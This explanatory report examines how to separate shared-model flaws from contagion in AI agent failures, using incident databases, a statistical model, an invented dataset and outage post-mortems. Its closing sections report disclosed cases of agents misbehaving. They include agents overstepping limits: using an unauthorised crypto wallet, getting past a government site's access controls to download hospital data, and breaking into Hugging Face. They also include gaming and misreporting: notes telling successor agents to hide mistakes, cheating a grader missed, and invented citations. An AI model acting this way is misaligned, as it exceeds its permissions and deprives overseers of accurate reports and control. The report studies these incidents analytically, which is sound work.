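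The AI Incident Database has a field for the systems involved, where editors enter the product or model if a source names it. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess the developer from a product's style or popularity. They also warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so the entry "ChatGPT" may not identify the base model. The organisation that reported incident 1828 did not name the models because it had not verified which were involved.

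Editors can also mark an incident as a *variant* of an earlier one if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced this category because one machine-learning system can produce many incidents. Editors label incidents as variants partly because their causes seem similar, so a researcher can't use the label as evidence that the causes are the same.

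Status pages record outages, which the AI Incident Database's editors exclude unless they cause serious harm. The exact start and end times on these pages let investigators check whether agents failed because their provider was down. A status page won't help when a model stays online but gives bad answers, and it doesn't list the provider's customers.

Companies hold the best evidence but have a strong reason to keep it private. McGregor (2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*) points out that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find a detailed, honest account of what went wrong. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would build a network of shared records, but says that after eight years this has not happened as planned.

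### How record-keeping produces false clusters

Public records of AI failures would cluster even if the systems failed independently. Suppose agents suffer 100 serious failures every month and newspapers normally report two of them. Then one dramatic case interests editors, and newspapers report ten the next month. Records rise fivefold right after a prominent failure, as they would under contagion, although the agents failed no more often than before.

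*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts press coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention, some lose it and others come and go. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of all AI news events is stable. Much of the increase may therefore come from journalists writing more about AI.

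Editors' research creates clusters too. Atherton describes noticing reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo and then searching back through the local press. Of the 148 new incidents, 15 concern Kosovo, and seven of those have dates between 5 and 16 May 2026. In a self-exciting model, this burst would look like failures that triggered one another. The election is a more likely cause of the videos, and the database contains so many of them because Atherton searched for them. Atherton warns readers not to treat such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurs.

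One event can also produce several records. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days and is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. In early October 2026 the OECD's monitor had three records for what looks like one wave of attacks on South Korean financial firms. The monitor can also merge separate events. A record from 1 December combines a British test of a model's hacking ability with a breach of Canadian government networks, which also has its own record. Human editors are more careful, but Atherton and McGregor allow a whole campaign and a notable event within it to be recorded as two incidents.

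A few duplicate records are enough to make independent events look dependent. Suppose nine events in ten produce one record and the tenth produces three. The average is 1.2 records per event, and the average of the squared number is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. If the events follow a Poisson distribution, double counting alone makes the variance of the number of records 1.8/1.2 = 1.5 times its mean. Das and colleagues found about the same excess for company defaults in bins of four.

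Incident dates are another problem. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, failing that, the date when harm began. Only if neither is available may editors use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report, with an article's publication date as a last resort. The OECD's dates are less reliable for showing when harm occurred. One record dated 1 December 2026 concerns personal data that had been exposed online for more than a year.

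Atherton's list shows that some dates are approximate even in the hand-edited database. Of the 119 dated incidents numbered 1471 to 1592, 14 fall on the first day of a month, compared with about four expected by chance. Editors probably knew only the month in many of these cases. A researcher who counted incidents by day would find false coincidences on those dates, much as missed interest payments made company defaults bunch together.

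Editors added the same 119 incidents in May, June and July 2026, but only 41 of them happened in those months. The others happened earlier, one of them in 2021. Recent months will therefore seem to have had fewer incidents than they did until editors add the rest. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a chart of the time between each incident and its first report, which could help a researcher decide how many recent months to leave out.

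Finally, nobody knows how many systems were at risk. If the number of refund agents doubles in a year, their failures will roughly double even if each agent is as reliable as before. The OECD's comparison with all AI news doesn't solve this because it divides by the number of news events, not the number of systems in use. Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

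A study could include only incidents above a minimum severity of harm, but severity is hard to judge from public reports. When MIT asked two reviewers to classify ten incidents, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models did at least as well against the reviewers' agreed answers, so better software may not help much when the reports lack detail.

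### What the reporting laws will add

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must report within 15 days of discovering an incident (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), or within 24 hours if harm is imminent (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

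The law, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). It does not require the model's name. When a developer reports its own incident, officials will at least know whose model was involved. But members of the public can also file reports, and they may not know whose model it was.

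Researchers won't see most of this information. CalMatters (2025) says the public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests, and even legislators and the governor may receive redacted versions. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists a yearly report to the legislature, starting on 1 January 2027, and Fisher Phillips notes these yearly reports will be anonymised. If they contain only yearly totals, they will have the same weaknesses as the yearly default counts that Mori studied.

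New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will add reports from large developers. The EU AI Act also requires some reporting, but McGregor says that it and the Californian law cover only the most serious cases, and that no infrastructure yet exists to collect, analyse and distribute the data at scale. Ten shops that overpay refunds for a week would almost certainly fall below the threshold. Reports under these laws would help to separate shared models from contagion only if officials released each incident's date, base model and affected systems.

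McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, because they have long shared information about software flaws. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define the main terms and provide for federal reporting.

### Precedents in hospitals and cybersecurity

No published study seems to have fitted a model with both a shared-model term and contagion to AI incidents. The closest example with real data comes from a psychiatric hospital. Brisley, Ross and colleagues modelled violent incidents in its 12 wards, which logged more than 5,000 between 2012 and 2021 (*Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes*, 2023). An incident could make others more likely in the same ward or in other wards, since patients met in communal areas.

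The hospital's records shared several problems with AI records. Staff wrote down the times afterwards and usually rounded them to five minutes, so about 11% of incidents shared a five-minute interval with another. The standard self-exciting model assumes that no two events happen at the same instant. Brisley and colleagues therefore divided time into five-minute bins and modelled the number of incidents in each.

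Staff also sounded an alarm throughout the hospital after especially violent incidents. Brisley and colleagues let these incidents affect other wards differently from other incidents, and this model predicted incidents better than the alternatives they tried. A widely reported AI failure may work like the alarm, by prompting attackers to copy it or owners to search their logs. As Brisley and colleagues acknowledge, though, the hospital incidents that triggered an alarm were also the worst ones, so the alarm's effect is hard to separate from that of the violence.

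The hospital model's background rate varied with the time of day but had no term for unobserved conditions that affected the whole hospital. If a heatwave made every ward tense for a week, the model could attribute the resulting incidents to spread between wards. An AI study needs such a term because a flaw in a shared base model can cause incidents in many systems at once, as the heatwave would in many wards.

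Cyber failures can have a shared cause or spread by contagion, since many firms can run the same vulnerable software and an intrusion into one can lead to an intrusion into another. Nagaraj and Lee combine a common shock with self-exciting failures in a model of AI agents and apply it to cyber events. They treat a bad update or a poisoned software component as a shock that hits the whole fleet at a time unrelated to the fleet's condition. A deliberate attacker, by contrast, chooses the target and the moment, and a base model with many users is a more rewarding target.

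If attackers concentrate on the most popular base model, its agents will fail together more often even if the model is no weaker than its rivals. In a statistical test, a high estimate for the hidden term would then show that the shared model mattered, but not that it was badly made. Nagaraj and Lee use invented parameters throughout and describe calibration to real deployments as the central problem they leave open.

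### Designing the study

The investigator should begin by defining a failure so precisely that two people reading the same log would agree on whether one occurred. For the refund agents, a failure might be any day on which an agent approves at least five refunds that break its shop's written rules. A fault that continues unrepaired for a week should count as one failure, not seven. The definition must not depend on whether anyone complained or the press reported it.

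Testing for the cause also requires a list of every agent in use, including those that never failed, with the dates when each started and stopped. This gives the number of agents at risk at any given time. An agent that is switched off can't fail, so its days offline don't count.

The investigator then records lineage and contact in separate matrices. The lineage matrix shows which base model each agent runs on. The contact matrix shows which agents can affect which others by sending messages, writing to a list that others read or overloading a shared service. Here are both matrices for four agents and two base models, M1 and M2.

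| Agent | Runs on M1 | Runs on M2 | Can reach A | Can reach B | Can reach C | Can reach D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Contact has a direction, since system A may be able to reach system B when B can't reach A. Both matrices also need dates, because organizations change models and open or close connections. If a vendor won't disclose its base model, comparing systems' failures on a fixed set of prompts might reveal it, as it did for Chang and colleagues' small models.

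The failure rate of agent *i* in time bin *t* is then

λᵢ(t) = exp[a + b·xᵢ(t) + Zₘ(t)] + κ Σⱼ Cⱼᵢ Fⱼ(t)

Here x contains observed conditions, such as the number of requests, the share of difficult ones and any outage on the provider's status page. Zₘ is the hidden condition of base model *m*, on which agent *i* runs. Cⱼᵢ is the contact matrix entry for agent *j* reaching agent *i*, and Fⱼ counts agent *j*'s recent failures, giving less weight to older ones. If the weights given to each failure over time add up to one, κ is the average number of further failures that one failure causes in each agent it can reach.

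Suppose the usual failure rate is 1% a day, systems that use M1 fail at five times that rate this week, and κ is 0.03, with its full effect coming the next day. If A fails on Monday, the failure rate on Tuesday is 5% for D, which shares A's model but has no contact with A, 4% for C, which has contact with A but uses a different model, and 8% for B, which shares A's model and has contact with A.

The hidden condition should be able to drift slowly and also jump when a developer releases an update. The study should include at least two base models, because with only one, a flaw in that model would be impossible to distinguish from a condition that affects every agent. Some faults spread only between copies of one model, so it would also make sense to estimate κ separately for contacts between agents on the same model and between agents on different models.

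The branching ratio has to stay below 1. If every agent can reach five others and κ is 0.03, the ratio is 5 × 0.03 = 0.15. For an uneven network, the ratio is κ times the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix.

As with company defaults, bin length has to suit the speed at which errors spread. Only failures in earlier bins can raise the rate in this equation, so if an error passes from A to B within a single bin, the model will tend to attribute B's failure to the hidden condition.

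### Fitting the model

The usual method is to choose the values that make the observed failures most probable. For the standard self-exciting model in continuous time, Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, write the logarithm of that probability as

Σ log λ(tₖ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

where the sum covers the times of the failures and the integral covers the whole period. With bins, it becomes the sum of log λ over the failures minus the sum of λ over every agent and bin, apart from a constant.

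This score rewards a high rate just before a failure and penalises it at other times. If a model raises the rate for certain agent-days from 1% to 4%, it gains log 4, or 1.39, for each failure on those days and loses 0.03 for each of those days, whether or not the agent fails. The increase improves the score if the agents fail on more than about 2% of those days.

The investigator should fit four versions of the statistical model, one with neither the hidden condition nor contagion, one with only the hidden condition, one with only contagion, and one with both. If contagion improves the fit only when the hidden condition is left out, the contagion term was probably capturing the effect of a shared flaw. Laub and colleagues cite a warning that the log-probability can be almost flat near its maximum, so that the answer depends on where the software starts its search. The investigator should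 therefore run each fit from several starting points.

Estimating a separate effect for every pair of agents is also unrealistic. Brisley and colleagues left out the hospital's communal areas because five of them had fewer than 40 incidents each, too few for an accurate model. Few AI agents will have that many serious failures. The model therefore has to use one κ for all agents, or perhaps two, one for each kind of contact.

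### A small invented data set

Suppose 40 refund agents run for 500 days, half on base model M1 and half on M2. They fail 200 times, or on 1% of agent-days. Each agent can reach five others, four on its own base model and one on the other. Connected agents therefore tend to share a base model, as they probably would in practice.

A simple count approximates the full model. After each failure, the investigator checks whether each of the other 39 agents fails the next day. This gives 7,800 checks of four kinds.

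| Relation to the agent that failed | Checks | Failures the next day | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model, no contact | 3,800 | 38 | 1% |
| Same model, no contact | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| Different model, contact | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Same model, contact | 800 | 64 | 8% |

The two middle rows are *negative controls*, comparisons in which one suspected cause can't operate. Agents on the same model without contact can't infect each other directly, so their 5% shows the effect of the shared model. The 4% for agents in contact on different models shows the effect of contact, provided they have no common weakness other than the base-model flaw this comparison rules out.

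Contact adds three percentage points to the failure rate whether or not the models are the same. That is 30 failures over the 1,000 checks with contact, so about 15% of the 200 failures came through contact. Cutting the connections would have prevented them. The shared model adds four points, but we can't convert that into a number of failures in the same way, because one failure can follow several others and appear more than once in the table.

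An investigator who had only the contact matrix would overestimate contagion. Agents in contact with a failed agent fail 7.2% of the time (72/1,000), compared with 1% on an average day. The difference implies 62 failures from contagion, twice the correct number. Comparing agents with and without contact but ignoring their models would still give 44.

If the checks were independent, chance alone would give a 95% interval of about 13 to 47 for the number of failures due to contact. The true interval is wider because several checks can fall on the same bad day. Contact between different models is the best protection against mistaking a shared flaw for contagion, but that row has the fewest checks and only eight failures. A study should include as many connections between different models as it can find.

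As another control, the investigator can count backwards, checking whether the receivers failed the day *before* the sender. If contact is one-way, a receiver can't have caused the sender's failure. With only the shared model at work, about 40 of the 800 checks on the same model and two of the 200 on different models should show a failure. If the backward counts were instead close to 64 and 8, the order of events would not support contagion.

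Even with these controls, agents in contact might fail together more often without any contagion, because they also use the same tool or handle the same customers. An investigator who knew of the shared tool could add it to the observed conditions. Otherwise, the surest solution is an experiment, such as blocking a few randomly chosen shops from the retailers' common list each week.

### Why public records are too thin

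Suppose newspapers report one in five of these failures, chosen at random. The investigator then has 40 failures instead of 200. But a pair of failures appears in the data only if newspapers report both, which happens one time in 25, so the 260 pairs in the table shrink to about ten, and the 72 with contact shrink to about three. If the dates are also wrong by even a few days, the investigator can't distinguish those three from the background.

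A public database would need far better coverage to overcome this, and it would still lack a contact matrix. Only organisations that operate or host many agents and keep exact logs of failures, models and messages could run the test today. McGregor advises companies to collect incident data internally and to have their lawyers help turn it into engineering requirements. A company that did so could test its own fleet without publishing any incidents, but outsiders would learn the result only if the company told them.

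## Incidents whose cause investigators tried to trace

A single incident is too little data for a statistical test, but investigators can often find its cause by reconstructing what happened. Engineers do this after many large outages, and companies sometimes publish the result as a *post-mortem*. Five questions make it easier to compare one case with another:

- Which component did the failing systems share?
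- Which system failed first?
- Could trouble in one system have reached the next through contact?
- Did any system that shared the component escape?
- Did any system that did not share it fail?

Two kinds of system matter most for telling causes apart. A system that used the shared component and kept working shows that the component alone was not enough to cause the failure. A system that failed without it must have had some other cause, which may have affected the rest too. But companies write post-mortems to explain what broke, and they seldom list what kept working.

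### Several products behind one login service

On 25 July 2026, ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models) failed together. In its post-mortem, OpenAI (2026) traced the failure to a configuration update that changed the routes to an internal service, which handles logins and other basic functions. The running version of the service could not handle the change, so it could no longer fetch user data, and requests that depended on that data failed. An outsider might have suspected a model, because these products run on the same family of models.

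The errors started at about 1:59 a.m. Pacific time and stopped at about 2:50, after engineers removed the new configuration. A bug then let an automatic process put it back. The errors returned at 4:24 and stopped at 4:58, after engineers had removed it again. This accidental repetition makes the evidence that the configuration caused the errors unusually strong, because a coincidence might explain one failure and recovery that matched the configuration but is unlikely to explain two.

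This was contagion if we count the login service as one of the systems, because its failure caused the products to fail. But no product caused another to fail, and for a retailer whose agent used the API, the outage was a common shock. It's unclear from the post-mortem whether any product used the service and kept working, or why only some users saw errors.

The outage was OpenAI's fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). OpenAI's post-mortems for that month give separate causes. On 14 July, a routing change sent too much traffic to too few servers. On 19 July, OpenAI lost a regional copy of a database during cloud maintenance. On 23 July, an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed network routes by mistake. None of the post-mortems mentions an earlier outage as a cause, though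 a self-exciting model fitted to the dates of that month's incidents could easily indicate contagion. A hidden condition, such as growth that strained every part of the system, could still have made all three incidents more likely, and separate post-mortems would not reveal it.

The 23 July outage also shows how a repair can cause a second failure. After service first recovered, the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic switched on across more regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic. Errors continued until engineers had the defences lifted.

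### A changed model and a faulty server

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said that several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

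The shared component was the model, so the change reached millions of conversations that had no contact with each other. The timing of the update and its withdrawal leaves little doubt that the new version was responsible. Which training change mattered most is less clear, because OpenAI had combined several. The case also involves many users of one product, not separately owned systems. To show that such systems failed together because they shared a model, an investigator would compare applications that had received the update with similar ones that had stayed on an older version of GPT-4o.

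In August 2025, some people who asked Claude a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine. It did not affect the same models on other companies' platforms, so the weights alone can't have been the cause. Anthropic found the fault in its own servers and, on 2 September, undid the change that caused it.

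Common ancestry or training cannot by itself explain why three Claude models went wrong in the same week, because some platforms were unaffected. Someone with only a table of failures by model would have suspected such a cause, since the table would not show the differences between platforms.

Two other faults overlapped with this one, and Anthropic wrote in its post-mortem that the resulting complaints "didn't point to any single cause". In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company also denied that it ever lowers model quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check the denial, but the documented faults are enough to explain the symptoms.

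### Three chatbots on one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were down at the same time for many users. The timeline below combines a WIRED report, which Fast Feed reposted, with times from Notebookcheck and from IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:37–5:56 | Errors on one model, Claude Sonnet 5 |
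| 6:23 | Anthropic reports errors on several larger Claude models |
| 6:30 | SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, reports an outage |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause of Claude's errors |
| 7:43 | ChatGPT and Codex start to fail |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 9:16 | Anthropic marks its outage as resolved |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI marks its outage as resolved |

Early press reports looked for a common cloud provider. 9to5Google suggested Microsoft's Azure, saying that all three companies used it and that user complaints about it had risen. Complaints are weak evidence, because people also report services that are working. Google's Gemini drew about 500 complaints that morning, by Notebookcheck's count, but Google never confirmed an outage. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud had reported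 no downtime, and that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were operating normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the companies might share something that public status pages don't cover. That is possible, but nobody has identified such a component for all three. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written record, still repeats the Azure theory and also dates the outage to June 2024.

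An outage at a data centre in Memphis may better explain why Claude and Grok failed together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its data centre there and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". ITPro notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Anthropic called its own problem an infrastructure issue and did not name an outside provider.

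Claude's first alert came seven minutes before Grok's, but this is hardly evidence against a common cause, because companies post alerts when they notice a problem, not when it begins. The errors on Claude Sonnet 5 began almost an hour before Grok's alert, so they fit a common cause less well and may have been a separate fault. Claude Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, seemed unaffected while the others were down, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026). Anthropic also uses data centres run by other companies, so Haiku might have been running elsewhere. A list of which data centre served each Claude model that morning would show whether it was.

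No public evidence connects ChatGPT with Memphis. OpenAI blamed a routing error of its own.

### Whether users leaving one service overloaded the next

ITPro also reports that some people on the social network X suggested a domino effect, in which users of Claude and Grok turned to ChatGPT during the outages in such numbers that it failed too. This would be contagion even though the companies' systems never exchange messages, because the first outages would have caused ChatGPT's by increasing its load.

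Retries make overload much worse. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally gets 90. A competing service fails, and its users add 15 requests a second, so the first service now gets 105 and rejects five. If users resend each rejected request a second later, the service gets 110 requests in the next second and rejects ten. After a minute it is getting 400 requests a second and rejecting three in four, although new requests are only 5% above capacity.

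In April 2026, a brief fault at OpenAI left too little spare capacity in the system that authorises ChatGPT requests. OpenAI says that retries, along with its caching and routing, then amplified the overload.

Load can also move between companies. When ChatGPT failed in June 2024, the search service Perplexity displayed a message in which it blamed a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. Anthropic attributed a later Claude outage to "unprecedented demand" at a time when many ChatGPT users were trying alternatives, a surge described in Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. That was not contagion in the sense used here, because those users were not fleeing a failure. A failure at one company doesn't always bring down its rivals. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* describes a ChatGPT outage of over ten hours in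 June 2025 as an opportunity for both competitors.

The order of events on 3 September fits the domino account, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Anthropic's alert and 73 minutes after SpaceXAI's. The recovery fits poorly, because ChatGPT came back at about 8:17, while Claude was down for another hour and Grok for nearly two, and their users still needed an alternative. This doesn't refute the domino account, since engineers could have restored an overloaded ChatGPT by adding capacity or limiting requests. Xinhua also mentions a second period of ChatGPT errors later, which would give the account some support if it began before Claude and Grok recovered.

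Gemini, an obvious alternative for the same users, had no confirmed outage. Relative size also matters, because users leaving a very large service can overload a small one more easily than the reverse. If Claude and Grok together had a fifth of ChatGPT's traffic and half of that traffic moved to ChatGPT, its load would rise by 10%, which would be dangerous only if it had little spare capacity.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't fully rule out overload. On 14 July, a routing change overloaded servers by sending ordinary traffic to too few of them. A similar error on 3 September could have been harmless in light traffic and serious when extra users arrived, but it could also have caused the whole outage without them. The domino account is therefore unlikely as the main explanation, though displaced users may have contributed.

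To decide, an investigator would need to compare ChatGPT's request rate from 6:23 to 7:43 with the rate at the same time on ordinary Thursdays. The press accounts don't give these figures. OpenAI's status page lists a write-up of the incident as published, and that write-up is the natural place to look for them.

One step in the spread of the failure is well documented. 9to5Google reports that Cursor, a coding tool that uses other companies' models, confirmed an outage and attributed it to the Claude and Grok outages. The failure had a clear path to Cursor, which sends its users' requests to those models. 9to5Google doesn't say whether Cursor users who had chosen a different model could keep working, which would show how much of the service failed.

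### Agents that read each other's notes

A wrong conclusion can pass between agents that are still working, whereas in an outage a service usually stops answering. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an example published by OpenAI, in which agents used Artifactory, an internal software repository, as a message board. They shared their progress, asked for help and acted on each other's notes. One agent read that others had judged a task impossible, called this "significant evidence" and decided that its own final answer would probably be incomplete too.

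The agent's written reasoning shows that it read the note before giving its verdict, so the contact path and its direction are certain. Few of the outage records contain evidence this direct. But written reasoning is not a complete account of what makes a model act, and the task may have been impossible, in which case the note spread a correct belief. If the agents shared a base model, each might have given up without reading the note. There was no comparison group of agents working on the same task with the same model but without access to the repository.

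Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct contact between agents without a company's logs. In September 2026 researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An edit history shows who wrote what and when, but not who read it. To show that an error spread, the researchers would also need logs of what the agents read, which only OpenAI has.

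### Nineteen cases, most from May or June

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents acted against instructions or without permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, with the earliest in January and the latest on 6 October. Shared models, shared working conditions and the timing of disclosure could each explain the cluster.

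The models are an obvious possible cause. In one June case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. Another report describes agents that left notes during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol telling their successors to hide mistakes. But all 19 cases come from one developer, so the list includes no systems without the shared component. Related models may also have learned the same bad behavior from the same training process. In another June case, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. The automatic grader marked some of its answers as correct. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argued that earlier training had probably rewarded cheating that the grader missed.

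The agents' working conditions are an equally plausible cause. Agents could reach outside websites during training and testing, and OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in both. A later fall in such incidents would be some evidence that access mattered, but it would not show which change had worked, because OpenAI also improved its grading, extended its monitoring and replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as its leading model.

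The timing of disclosure explains part of the pattern. OpenAI published its reporting framework only in September, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July and the wiki posts were discovered. It did not learn of three of the June incidents until August or September. If such delays are typical, the drop after June may be an illusion, like the shortage of recent incidents in the AI Incident Database. Delays can't explain why the list has so few cases from before May, but that may be because investigators searched the May and June logs most thoroughly.

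The count is also rough. One of the 19 reports covers notes that appeared 27 times in a single training run, and another covers invented citations that go back to October 2025. Since the framework is voluntary, OpenAI may hold back other cases. The list shows that agents from one company misbehaved repeatedly and that some of them influenced each other, but not that misbehaviour peaked in May and June. To check that, readers would need OpenAI to release the number of training and test runs each month, broken down by model and by whether the agents had internet access, and to say which logs it had searched.

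### What tracing and counting can each establish

Tracing works on a single event and, unlike Rigobon's equations, can distinguish a server fault from a flaw in a base model. The Thai characters appeared only on Anthropic's servers, which was enough to tell the two apart. Tracing can also use accidents, such as the faulty configuration that came back two hours later.

It is poor at judging coincidence, because people investigate overlapping outages precisely because they overlap. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) lists 24 incidents at Anthropic that month, totalling 88.8 hours, and 14 at OpenAI, totalling 44.8 hours. If they had occurred at random and independently, the expected number of overlapping pairs would be

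24 × 14 × (3.7 + 3.2)/744 = 3.1

where 3.7 and 3.2 are the average lengths in hours and 744 is the number of hours in the month. Overlaps between these two companies are therefore ordinary. At January's rate, the chance that an OpenAI incident would begin during the 2 hours and 46 minutes when both Claude and Grok were down is about 5%. The figure is rough. Most incidents are smaller than that of 3 September, which makes it too high, while engineers probably change more on weekday mornings, which makes it too low. Still, if the Memphis data centre accounts for Claude and Grok, ChatGPT's failure on the same morning needs no special explanation.

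Counting failures across many agents can also detect causes that don't show up in any single case. In the invented records of 40 refund agents, contact with a failed agent on another base model raised the next-day failure rate from 1% to 4%. Post-mortems might correctly trace each failure after such contact to a confusing customer message. Only a comparison with agents that had no contact would show that three of every four of these failures would not have happened without it.
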